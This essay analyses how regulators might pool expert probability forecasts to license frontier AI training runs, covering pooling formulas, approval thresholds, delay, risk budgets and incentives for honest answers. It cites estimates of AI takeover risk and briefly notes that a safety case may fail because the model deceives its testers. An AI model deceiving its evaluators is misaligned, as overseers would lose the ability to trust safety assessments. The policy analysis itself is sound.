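Many forecasting researchers adjust the pool after computing it. Extremizing, in its usual form, moves a pooled probability p further from 50% by raising its odds to a power a greater than 1:

t(p) = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving an average forecast closer to 0% or 100% can make it more accurate. First, random errors pull an average towards the middle of the scale. If the best possible estimate is 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but can be far too low. Second, forecasters who know they are missing information keep their estimates closer to 50%. If ten people each say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons could be much more confident.

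Neyman's coin example shows when the second reason applies. A coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and two experts each see one flip come up heads. Each should then give a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip. Two-thirds is also the right pooled answer if both saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, the right answer is three-quarters, but any average of their forecasts is still two-thirds, which is too close to one-half.

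The evidence that extremizing works comes largely from questions about world affairs. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 people. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) tested several formulas on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With more weight on recent forecasts, the mean of the probabilities had a Brier score of 0.122, the median 0.121 and the mean of the log-odds 0.116 (lower is better). Extremizing the mean of the log-odds, which moves it further from 50%, reduced the score to 0.111.

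These results favour the logarithmic pool, but about 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved positively, so we can't tell from them which formula is better at distinguishing 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. Baron and colleagues also chose the Brier score as their target because they assumed that decision-makers' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas a licensing authority has one threshold, close to zero.

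In the five-expert example, extremizing the linear pool with a = 2.5, the value Baron and colleagues use to illustrate their formula, reduces it from 12.2% to 0.7%. The regulator then approves the run, although no expert has changed an answer or given a new reason.

For a rare event, pushing the pooled forecast away from 50% may move it in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that analysts should measure extremity from the base rate that everyone starts with. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast there is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. In Sevilla's data, pushing the pool away from the 36% base rate did better than pushing it away from 50%, with a Brier score of 0.106, though Sevilla knew that base rate only in hindsight.

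Suppose the five experts all started from a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and adjusted it as they learned about the run. Their logarithmic pool of 1.0% is then far above the base rate, so extremizing should raise it further. Extremizing away from the base rate by a factor of 1.73, which Sevilla recommends for large panels, gives 23%. Extremizing away from 50% by the same factor gives 0.04%. The first result is more than 600 times the second, and nobody knows the base rate for AI catastrophes.

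Shared information further weakens the case for extremizing. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that when experts rely on the same evidence, the best pool may be less extreme than the average. Baron and colleagues also found cases in which the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. AI experts read many of the same papers, and there is no set of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a, so a licensing rule should leave extremizing out.

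### Averaging quantiles

When experts give distributions for a quantity, the analyst faces a similar choice. One option is to average the experts' 5% quantiles, their medians and their 95% quantiles separately, but the resulting range can exclude every expert's median. For example, Experts B and C earlier estimated what percentage of a set of hacking tasks a model would complete. Expert B's quantiles were 5, 10 and 15, and Expert C's were 40, 60 and 80. The averages are 22.5, 35 and 47.5, a range that lies above B's median and below C's.

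Expert B puts the chance that the model completes more than 60% of the tasks at 2%, and Expert C puts it at 50%. Averaging their distributions gives 26%. Averaging their quantiles gives about 4%, because it replaces two conflicting views with a fairly confident one between them. A regulator that refuses licences when this chance exceeds 5% would grant the licence if it averaged the quantiles.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* argues for averaging quantiles. Both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution, which can be an improvement when averaging probabilities makes the distribution too wide. The paper uses professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation.

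Tests on expert panels are much less favourable to averaging quantiles. Colson and Cooke report that Bamber and colleagues examined 33 studies that used Cooke's method. The averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of them, when chance alone would explain only one or two, and below 0.001 in nine. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, extended the comparison to 49 studies. Quantile averaging scored below 0.05 in 28 of these, while the equally weighted linear pool, which averages the experts' distributions, did so in two. A safety regulator should therefore average distributions rather than quantiles.

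### Rules that keep disagreement visible

Any single pooled number can represent a view that nobody on the panel holds. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. With equal weights, a linear pool gives 10% and a logarithmic pool gives 1.7%, neither of which is close to what either group believes.

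The simplest remedy is to publish every member's answer and reasons next to the pooled figure. Legislators can then see that the panel has split, and outsiders can recalculate the result with another formula. But a range from 0.01% to 50% doesn't settle whether an official should approve a training run, and an official who has already decided can quote whichever end supports that decision. The approval process therefore also needs a decision rule.

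A regulator could instead require a certain share of the panel to put the risk below the limit. If the rule requires four members out of five, the example panel fails, because only three put the risk below 2%. Members only have to judge whether the risk is below the limit, which is easier than choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and an extreme estimate counts as only one vote. Martini and Sprenger note that a group may reasonably use a different quorum when a mistake would have severe consequences.

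However, counting heads ignores the size of each estimate. If four members say 1.9% and the fifth says 90%, the run passes. If three say 0.001% and two say 2.1%, it fails. The linear pool would reverse both decisions, because it gives 19.5% in the first case and 0.8% in the second. The result also depends on whom the regulator appointed, since replacing one sceptic with one worried researcher can change it.

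The third option is to let a minority force a review but not refuse the licence. For example, the rule could suspend approval whenever two of five members put the risk at 10% or more. This suits the virus example, in which one person had checked the database and the others hadn't. The review lets that person present the evidence, and it can also reveal that a dissenter misread the question.

On AI catastrophe, however, such a minority will often exist for reasons that have little to do with the application. About one tournament participant in twenty gave an extinction risk above 37%. If one such answer could trigger a review, about 40% of ten-person panels drawn from similar people would trigger one. Reviews would become routine, and developers would have grounds to complain that the same general argument delayed every run. Requiring the minority to identify a danger specific to the run would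 help, as would a fixed deadline and a limit of one review per application. But requiring a specific danger would exclude the general argument that nobody knows how to control very capable systems, which may be correct and apply to every applicant.

A regulator could also reconvene the panel when the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median fall on different sides of the limit, as in the five-expert example, to examine the reasons behind the highest and lowest answers. If all three fall on the same side, the decision can stand. The rule must still name the formula that decides if no one changes their answer. The linear pool is the better default for a harm measured in deaths, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability, and an expert who dismisses the danger can't cancel everyone else's estimates by giving an even smaller probability.

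## Setting the approval threshold

Whatever formula pools the panel's answers, the regulator needs a limit to compare the result with. The examples so far used 1% or 2% without justification. AI experts can't supply the figure, because it depends on value judgments about how much people would gain from the new model and how bad a catastrophe would be. Once a legislature or regulator has put rough values on both, the limit can be calculated with simple algebra.

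Let p be the probability that the run ends in catastrophe, L the loss if it does, and B the benefit if it doesn't, with both compared to a world where the run never happens. On average, approving the run is worth

(1 − p)B − pL

which is positive if

p < B/(B + L)

If L is 1,000 times B, the limit is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If L is a million times B, the limit is about one in a million.

B should cover only what this run adds. If similar models are already on sale, the benefit is the improvement over them, which may be small. This benefit is hard to measure. Maritime regulators have used company revenue to estimate benefits when setting their limits, but *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* points out that revenue may not reflect many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. The regulator also shouldn't use the applicant's values, because a company keeps much of the benefit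 and bears little of the loss. Even self-interested people who would die in the catastrophe may accept more risk than is good for everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept still larger ones.

### What extinction would cost

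The limit can be very high or very low, depending on whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to about 1,400 because new medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Each person stands to gain 1,360 years or lose 40, so the formula gives a limit of 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

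In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. In an online discussion, a reply defending the paper called this stance a possible part of a more complex view, rather than the right view all things considered.

If the only alternative is never launching, including future generations changes the 97% figure less than one might expect, because they too would exchange short lives for long ones. Including them matters much more when the alternative is a delay. Someone due to be born in 2200 loses almost nothing if the launch waits five years, but would never live if the launch killed their ancestors. Bostrom's earlier work showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be best when they reduce existential risk.

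Economists who give the future a lot of weight can reach very strict limits on risk. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the long-run risk of extinction never exceeds one in a million. A benevolent planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid that risk, particularly if AI brings fast growth and the planner discounts the future only slightly.

### Comparing approval with delay

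A regulator that refuses a licence this year can grant it next year, so "never" is seldom the real alternative. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if the run starts now, p₁ the probability if it waits, and C the cost of waiting. Approving now is worth (1 − p₀)B − p₀L, and waiting is worth (1 − p₁)B − p₁L − C. Approving now is therefore better only if

(p₀ − p₁)(B + L) < C

When L is far larger than B, this is almost the same as (p₀ − p₁)L < C, which means that the risk that waiting removes, multiplied by the loss, has to be smaller than the cost of waiting.

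Suppose a year's delay reduces the benefit by 5% and L is again 1,000 times B. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.05/1,000, or 0.005 percentage points. A run with a risk of 0.01% is well below the 0.1% limit, but it should still be delayed if a year of safety work would cut that risk by more than half.

The delay in the earlier example lowered the risk only from 2% to 1.9%, but if the loss really is 1,000 times the benefit, that is twenty times the reduction needed to justify waiting. If waiting instead raises the risk because a careless competitor takes the lead, a larger L strengthens the case for going ahead.

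The regulator needs both a comparison with delay and a limit on risk. If delay cannot reduce a run's 5% risk, the run passes the comparison, but the regulator should still refuse it if the limit is 0.1%.

When the year ends, the regulator can apply the same test again. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the seventh year of waiting removes 0.0078 percentage points and the eighth only 0.0039. The regulator should therefore wait seven years, giving up 35% of the benefit in total. If safety research stalls, the delay should end much sooner, unless the risk is still above the limit.

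No panel can distinguish a risk of 0.010% from one of 0.005%, but its members may be able to judge whether a stated programme of work would remove a tenth of the risk. That judgement is often sufficient. If the risk is 1%, removing a tenth of it lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, far more than the 0.005 required.

Delay would do much more harm if a successful launch would immediately prevent nearly all deaths. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If only living people count, a year's delay would then be about 0.8% as bad as the deaths of all 8 billion. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to reduce the risk of everyone dying by about 0.8 percentage points, more than 150 times as much as in the example above. In Bostrom's model, waiting a few years is often still better when the initial risk is high. Few individual training runs will determine whether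 humanity gets medicine that can prevent these deaths, so delaying one licence should usually do far less harm.

### Rivals who don't wait

Since p₁ includes the danger from everyone who continues training, a rival's plan to continue can weaken the case for delay. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* warns that this reasoning can excuse recklessness, because each company can argue that its competitors will take the same risk anyway.

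Suppose two companies each want to train a model that carries a 2% risk, and the second model would add almost nothing to the danger from the first. If the regulator judges each application on the assumption that the other company will go ahead, refusing either one appears to remove almost no risk, so it approves both. Refusing both would have removed two percentage points of risk. A regulator with authority over both companies should therefore judge their applications together. If one company is abroad, refusing the other does remove very little risk, and only an international agreement can increase that benefit.

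Rivals also limit how long a delay can last. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that must stay under a monthly cap on risk without falling more than a year behind its normal schedule. Lifland and colleagues think a rival would need about that long to catch up if the leader stopped.

In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody did any safety research. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety research, halving the danger takes 2.9 months, so meeting the cap takes at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can satisfy both the cap and the deadline.

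One policy that can satisfy both is to do safety research first and then follow the usual development path with a smaller share of the company's growing computing power. At the lowest productivity for which this works, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on data. An 8% risk is still eighty times the 0.1% limit, so a regulator using that limit would refuse approval unless it thought a rival would otherwise do worse.

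Waiting can also help when research doesn't make the system any safer, because the regulator may learn that it is dangerous. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, and a year of studying existing models would reveal the danger in half of the catastrophic cases. The regulator would then refuse the licence, so waiting reduces the risk to 0.5%. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this kind of learning when nobody can reverse a technology's growth. It proves that a cap on how fast a company may scale up, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives, gives the best guaranteed result whatever else the company knows and however little it cares about harm to others. In the paper's model, some lessons come only from building larger systems, so a complete halt can slow learning.

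### Adding up the runs

A limit on the risk of each run doesn't limit the total risk across runs. Suppose a regulator approves fifty runs over several years, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To keep the total at 1%, the average risk per run would have to be about 0.02%.

The total risk could be much smaller if the runs share a cause of failure. If the 1% reflects doubt about a single control method that all fifty developers use, and the first run would expose any flaw, the total stays near 1%. It could also be larger, since later models will be more capable. The regulator should therefore ask the panel about the whole licensing period as well as each run.

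Per-run limits also give developers a reason to split one large project into several smaller applications. Separate limits for separate dangers have a similar weakness, because the total risk can exceed the limit on each danger. Abaluck suggests that a regulator tracking several kinds of catastrophe might use the highest of their probabilities as its headline figure. With ten independent dangers at 1% each, that figure would be 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.6%. US rocket launch rules once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three dangers combined replaced the separate limits, which kept the permitted total about the same.

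A risk budget limits the combined risk of all licensed runs. The regulator might allow a total risk of 1% for all frontier runs over ten years and subtract each licensed run's estimated risk. A run with a risk of 0.2% would use a fifth of the budget. If the first few applicants used it all, the regulator would have to turn away later applicants, even those with safer and more useful models. To avoid this, it could release the budget in yearly portions or rank applications by benefit per unit of risk.

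Counting runs misses the danger from models already in use. Gan distinguishes the risk of advancing to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability rises, from the risk of operating a model, which grows every month. A monthly limit covers both. If the monthly risks add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Under a limit of 1% per company per month, three companies could create a combined risk of 30% a year. Lifland and colleagues based that example limit on what the United States could achieve alone. In their illustration, assessors expect a full-speed race to carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. Spread over the longer period, a 40% risk is roughly 1% per company per month. The limit would be stricter if China adopted similar rules and looser if China accelerated.

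### Testing the mean or a high percentile

The risk of a run may depend on something nobody knows yet, such as whether a new control method works. The regulator can then compare either the mean of the possible risks or a high percentile, such as the 95th, with its limit. The two invented cases below use a limit of 0.1%.

| What the regulator believes | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 97% chance that the risk is 0.001%, 3% chance that it is 10% | 0.30% (refuse) | 0.001% (approve) |
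| 90% chance that the risk is 0.001%, 10% chance that it is 0.5% | 0.05% (approve) | 0.5% (refuse) |

In the top row, using the 95th percentile leads to approval of a run with three times the permitted risk, even though people often assume that a high percentile is cautious. The 95th percentile ignores the worst 5% of possibilities, which account for nearly all the danger. Both formulas above require the overall probability of catastrophe, which is the mean.

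A percentile is more useful for deciding when to investigate. In the bottom row, the run's mean risk is within the limit, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its risk is five times the limit. If a month of testing would show whether the control method works, the regulator should ask for the test before approving the run. A sensible rule would refuse a run if the mean is too high, and refer it for further investigation if only the percentile is.

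The percentile has to come from a distribution like these, or from experts' distributions for a rate. Taking the 95th percentile of ten members' individual answers would give the most worried member a veto, or nearly one.

### Three zones

With a single limit, the regulator must treat risks of 0.099% and 0.101% differently, although no panel can tell them apart. Many industries use two limits instead. Regulators consider risks above the upper limit unacceptable and require nothing further for risks below the lower one. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle (ALARP) from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Operators must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Critics call this vague, and some say it encourages excessive caution.

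For AI licences, the regulator might approve runs below 0.01%, refuse those above 1%, and refer the rest. The comparison with delay fits in the middle zone, since delay is one of the safety measures an applicant could take. ALARP is stricter than the comparison alone, which requires the developer to wait only if the reduction in risk outweighs the losses from delay. If "grossly disproportionate" meant a factor of ten, ALARP would require the developer to wait even for a reduction one-tenth as large, so 0.0005 percentage points would be enough in the earlier example.

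Experts support risk thresholds, with reservations. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* measured agreement on a scale from −2 to 2. Average support was 1.25 for a line above which risk is unacceptable, 0.91 for a line below which it is broadly acceptable, and 0.90 for keeping risk between the two as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). But the average was exactly 0 on whether crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, mainly because respondents didn't trust current methods of estimating risk. They agreed much more strongly, at 1.49, that the company should examine the system further. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* similarly recommends that risk thresholds "inform, but not determine" decisions until the estimates improve.

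When panel members disagree by factors of a hundred, the pooled figure for many runs will probably fall in the middle zone, between 0.01% and 1%, so most of the effort will go into deciding what happens after a referral.

### Limits in other industries and for AI

Some people want AI to be at least as safe as flying. Price (2023), a philosopher and former director of a Cambridge centre on existential risk, uses this comparison in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, flying has roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The table compares it with other published figures, and most of the figures for industry come from *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*.

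| Source or industry | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US civil aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| British workplaces | Death of a worker | Unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000 a year |
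| Dutch nuclear plants | Accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion a year |
| Price | AI catastrophe that threatens the species | At most 1 in 10 million |
| Lifland and colleagues | Existential catastrophe | 1% per company per month, as an example |
| Abaluck | Human extinction | Immediate action needed above 10% within a year |
| Bostrom | Death of everyone alive | 97%, the break-even point for launching now or never |

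Part of the difference comes from the units. Lifland and colleagues call their own limit "enormously high" next to aviation's 1 in a billion, but their limit is per month and aviation's is per hour. An aircraft that stayed in the air for a month at the permitted hourly risk would have about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of disaster. The AI limit is still about 14,000 times looser, even though the outcome is far worse. Price's bound doesn't specify a unit of exposure, and 1 in 10 million per training run is a very different standard from 1 in 10 million per year or per century.

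The number of victims matters too. A limit on each person's risk of death works for a factory, but a disaster that could strike anywhere in the world spreads the risk over 8 billion people. If a catastrophe would kill a million of them at random, a limit of one in a million per person per year would allow a 0.8% chance of that catastrophe each year. Regulators therefore often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the country and the industry.

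The Dutch nuclear rule limits the probability of an accident that kills ten people to 1 in 100,000 a year. If the death toll is N times larger, the limit is N² times smaller. Extending the rule to a million deaths would give a limit of one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) a year, which no regulator could check.

Extinction is simpler in this respect, because everyone's risk of death equals the probability of the event. Three companies at the limit of 1% a month would create a yearly risk about 3,000 times what British regulators consider unacceptable for a nuclear plant's neighbours, if existential catastrophe meant death for everyone. (It also includes permanent loss of control over the future, which people might survive.)

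The limits differ mainly because they assume different alternatives. A country that refuses a nuclear plant can burn gas, and passengers can stay at home, so those limits can be close to zero. Lifland and colleagues assume that refusing American runs would not stop Chinese ones, and Bostrom assumes that everyone alive will otherwise die within decades. Neither argument shows that a 1% monthly risk or a 97% gamble is acceptable in general. If the United States and China could enforce a joint halt, the main reason for accepting the 1% risk would disappear.

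Abaluck says that even a modest existential risk could justify a shutdown, and his 10% figure doesn't imply that 9% is tolerable. A 10% limit would be right under the simplest formula only if extinction were just nine times as bad as the run's success would be good.

Survey respondents gave nearly equal support to setting the limit by expert opinion, figures from other safety-critical industries, and cost-benefit analysis (all about 0.6). They were neutral about inferring it from risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, and doubted that other industries' limits apply to AI. Cost-benefit analysis has the advantage that anyone who objects to the limit can see which value of B, L or C to dispute.

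### When the argument may be wrong

The strictest limits raise a problem of evidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound, and the argument might not be. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

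P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a one in a million chance of catastrophe, which makes the overall probability about a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's estimate further would hardly change the total.

Serious flaws in scientific papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many other papers have flaws that don't warrant retraction. Physicists have made such errors about catastrophic risks. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven put the risk of destroying the Earth through one exotic process at less than 2 in a billion per year. The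 argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong.

The collider's safety analysis was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, when nobody would be around to do the analysis if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed the flaw. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody knew that when the machine started.

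According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that its collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the physics must be vastly greater.

If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. Advanced AI does have plausible mechanisms for causing a disaster, and Price adds that the probabilities people give for one are "very far from tiny".

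For a training run, the second term could be large. Suppose a developer argues that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million. The panel thinks there is a 2% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk is then at least 0.02%, or 200 times the developer's figure. Even if the panel kept its 1% estimate, it would need to be 99.99% sure that the argument had no serious flaw to meet a limit of one in a million. That confidence is hard to justify for a new kind of system, especially since the argument might be flawed because the model can deceive its testers.

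We can sometimes know very small probabilities. Lottery operators know the odds exactly, and airlines can compare their safety estimates with the record of millions of flights. A regulator that sets a limit of one in a million for AI has neither kind of evidence, so in practice it will either refuse almost every frontier run or accept numbers that nobody can support. If it believes the stakes justify the limit, refusing is the consistent choice, but it should say openly that it has imposed something close to a ban.

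The panel can at least make the problem visible by giving three numbers: the risk if the safety argument is sound, the chance that it isn't, and the risk if it isn't. This also shows whether members have already allowed for error in their overall estimates, so the analyst doesn't count it twice.

The best remedy Ord and colleagues offer is a second, independent argument, which protects people if the first one fails. A developer might support tests of the model's behaviour with a separate demonstration that it couldn't do much damage even if it tried. If each argument had a 2% chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail only once in 2,500 cases. Failures are seldom fully independent, however, because the same team may write both arguments and misunderstand the model in the same way. If the second argument fails in 30% of the cases where the first does, it would cut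 the risk from model error in the example above from 0.02% to 0.006%. This reduction of 0.014 percentage points is nearly three times what was needed to justify a year's delay when the loss is 1,000 times the benefit. A regulator with those values should therefore make the developer wait if the second argument would take a year to build.

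## When the panel's answers decide the outcome

Once a regulator publishes its limit, every panel member knows which numbers will stop a training run. People answering an ordinary survey have little reason to misreport their best guess, but panel members may have a strong reason, and it needn't be selfish. A member might believe the risk is 3%, think nobody should accept more than 1%, and expect most colleagues to answer below 1%. An honest answer might let the run go ahead, so this member may feel obliged to exaggerate.

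*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives an example of the problem. A mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, and will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance is above a certain threshold. If the forecaster is related to the hall's owner, they may overstate the chance of rain.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule pays forecasters so that, on average, they can't do better than by stating what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer does worse. A flat fee of $5 is proper but gives no reason to be accurate, whereas the Brier score is strictly proper. If a member believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected penalty is

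p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the answer, and the term before it is zero only when r equals p.

Suppose the regulator pays each member $10,000 minus $10,000 times the Brier score. A member who believes the risk is 3% expects to lose $291 of the $10,000 by reporting 3%, $300 by reporting zero, and $9,700 by reporting 100%. The rule strongly discourages extreme exaggeration but barely discourages reporting a small risk as zero.

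The mayor can pay the forecaster this way because everyone will see whether it rains, wherever the ceremony takes place. If a regulator refuses a training run, nobody learns what the run would have done. If it approves the run and everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or be paid. That leaves only the case where the run goes ahead and people survive, and then the best score goes to whoever put the risk at zero. A member who cared only about the money would therefore say zero, whatever they believed.

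Survivors could score forecasts of a smaller harm, such as a million deaths, but only for approved runs and perhaps only after years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider forecasting tournaments poorly suited to existential risk for similar reasons: feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### Why the regulator would have to gamble

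The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 1999 that a decision-maker could open a prediction market for each option, act on the prices, and cancel all bets on the options it rejected. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out a flaw in the incentives. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the flaw with a company choosing between solar and wind power.

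The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will pay her for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses. If she is honest, it chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't changed that forecast. If she claims that wind has no chance, it chooses solar, and she can expect a score of 2/9 for correcting that forecast. She therefore expects to earn more by steering the company towards the option she believes is worse.

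Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring system for a group of forecasters can reward honesty about every option only if the decision-maker might choose any of them, whatever the forecasts are. Suppose the rest of a licensing panel is so worried that the run will be refused whatever the last member says. Two possible last members agree about everything except how dangerous the run would be. Since the run won't happen, no later event can show which of them is right, and both expect the same payment for any given answer. The same answer therefore pays best for both, but it can't be honest for both.

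The regulator could restore the incentive by drawing lots, approving a dangerous-looking run one time in 1,000 and otherwise refusing it. If the run went ahead, the regulator would have to multiply the scores for that forecast by 1,000, to make up for the times when the run was refused and the forecast couldn't be scored. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will work equally hard on every question if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be chosen.

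*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) is one attempt to escape this requirement. It notes that drawing lots makes decisions less efficient, because the decision-maker must sometimes take an option that looks worse. An energy company might accept that in exchange for good advice, but a licensing authority can't. Suppose the panel sees a 10% chance that a run will kill a million people. Approving such runs once in 1,000 draws would cause an average of 100 deaths per draw. Approving them once in a million draws would reduce the average to 0.1 deaths, but a $100 reward for accuracy would have to become $100 million.

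If a random draw required the regulator to approve a run that looked dangerous, the regulator would probably refuse, and panel members who expected this would have no reason to be honest. Imagining that a coin toss decides whether a run goes ahead can help members understand the question, but only a real toss gives them an incentive to answer it honestly. The regulator could safely delay a few harmless-looking runs at random, but that would only help it score forecasts of what happens when a run is delayed.

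In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study what a decision-maker can learn from an expert without choosing between options at random. A payment scheme can reward the expert for recommending the best option and honestly stating its expected value, but not for revealing anything else about its possible outcomes. If the scheme also paid for predicting the outcome accurately, the expert would favour options that are easy to predict. Under a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest forecast scores 1 for an option certain to end badly, but 0.1 for a better option with ten equally likely outcomes.

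The schemes that work amount to giving experts shares in the decision-maker's project, and no expert may profit from its failure. If a run can end only in success or catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe can be calculated from the run's expected value, so a regulator could in theory get an honest estimate of that probability for a run the expert recommends approving. If the expert wants the run stopped, the regulator would get that recommendation but no reliable estimate of the danger. Suitable shares would also be hard to create, because shares in the developer reward profit rather than public benefit, and no share is worth anything after extinction.

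Abaluck's automated tripwire has the same gap, because a forecast that stops development also stops anyone from finding out whether it was right. He also suggests that companies could run internal prediction markets and give employees money they must use to trade. If a price in one of these markets could halt a training run, the traders would have the same reasons to mislead as the solar expert.

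### How far one answer can move the result

Because payments can't guarantee honesty, the regulator needs to know how far one dishonest answer can move the result. On a ten-member panel with equal weights, a member who believes the risk is 3% can raise the mean by 9.7 percentage points by answering 100%, but can lower it by only 0.3 points by answering 0%. If the limit is below 10%, any member can force a refusal, but none can force an approval alone.

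Suppose the limit is 1% and the other nine members answer 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.7%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%. The trimmed mean in the table leaves out the two highest and two lowest answers and averages the remaining six.

| Tenth member's answer | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (honest) | 0.94% | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| 4% | 1.04% | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| 100% | 10.64% | 0.70% | 0.60% |
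| Zero | 0.64% | 0.47% | 0.40% |

An expert can turn an approval into a refusal by answering 4%, which nobody could recognise as a lie, whereas an answer of 100% would look absurd. Even if someone could later observe the outcome, the Brier payment would hardly discourage this lie, because it would raise the expert's expected loss only from $291 to $292. Boutilier shows that a decision-maker can limit such lies by making the penalties steeper near its decision limit, but this also requires an outcome to score.

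The median and the trimmed mean don't change when a panelist whose answer is already near the top exaggerates further, but both fall if that panelist answers zero instead. The trimmed mean leaves out the zero, but it still falls because a 0.1% answer enters the middle group and the 1.5% answer drops out of it.

Banks had this kind of influence over LIBOR, an interest rate that lenders used to price mortgages and car loans. For the dollar rate, 16 banks reported their borrowing costs each day, and the rate was the average of the middle eight figures (InvestmentNews, *Collusion illusion*). Even a figure too high to be counted could shift the average, because it pushed another bank's figure into the middle group. In *A Mechanism for LIBOR*, Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman (2017) explain that banks could profit from moving the rate by even a fraction of a basis point (a hundredth of a percentage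 point).

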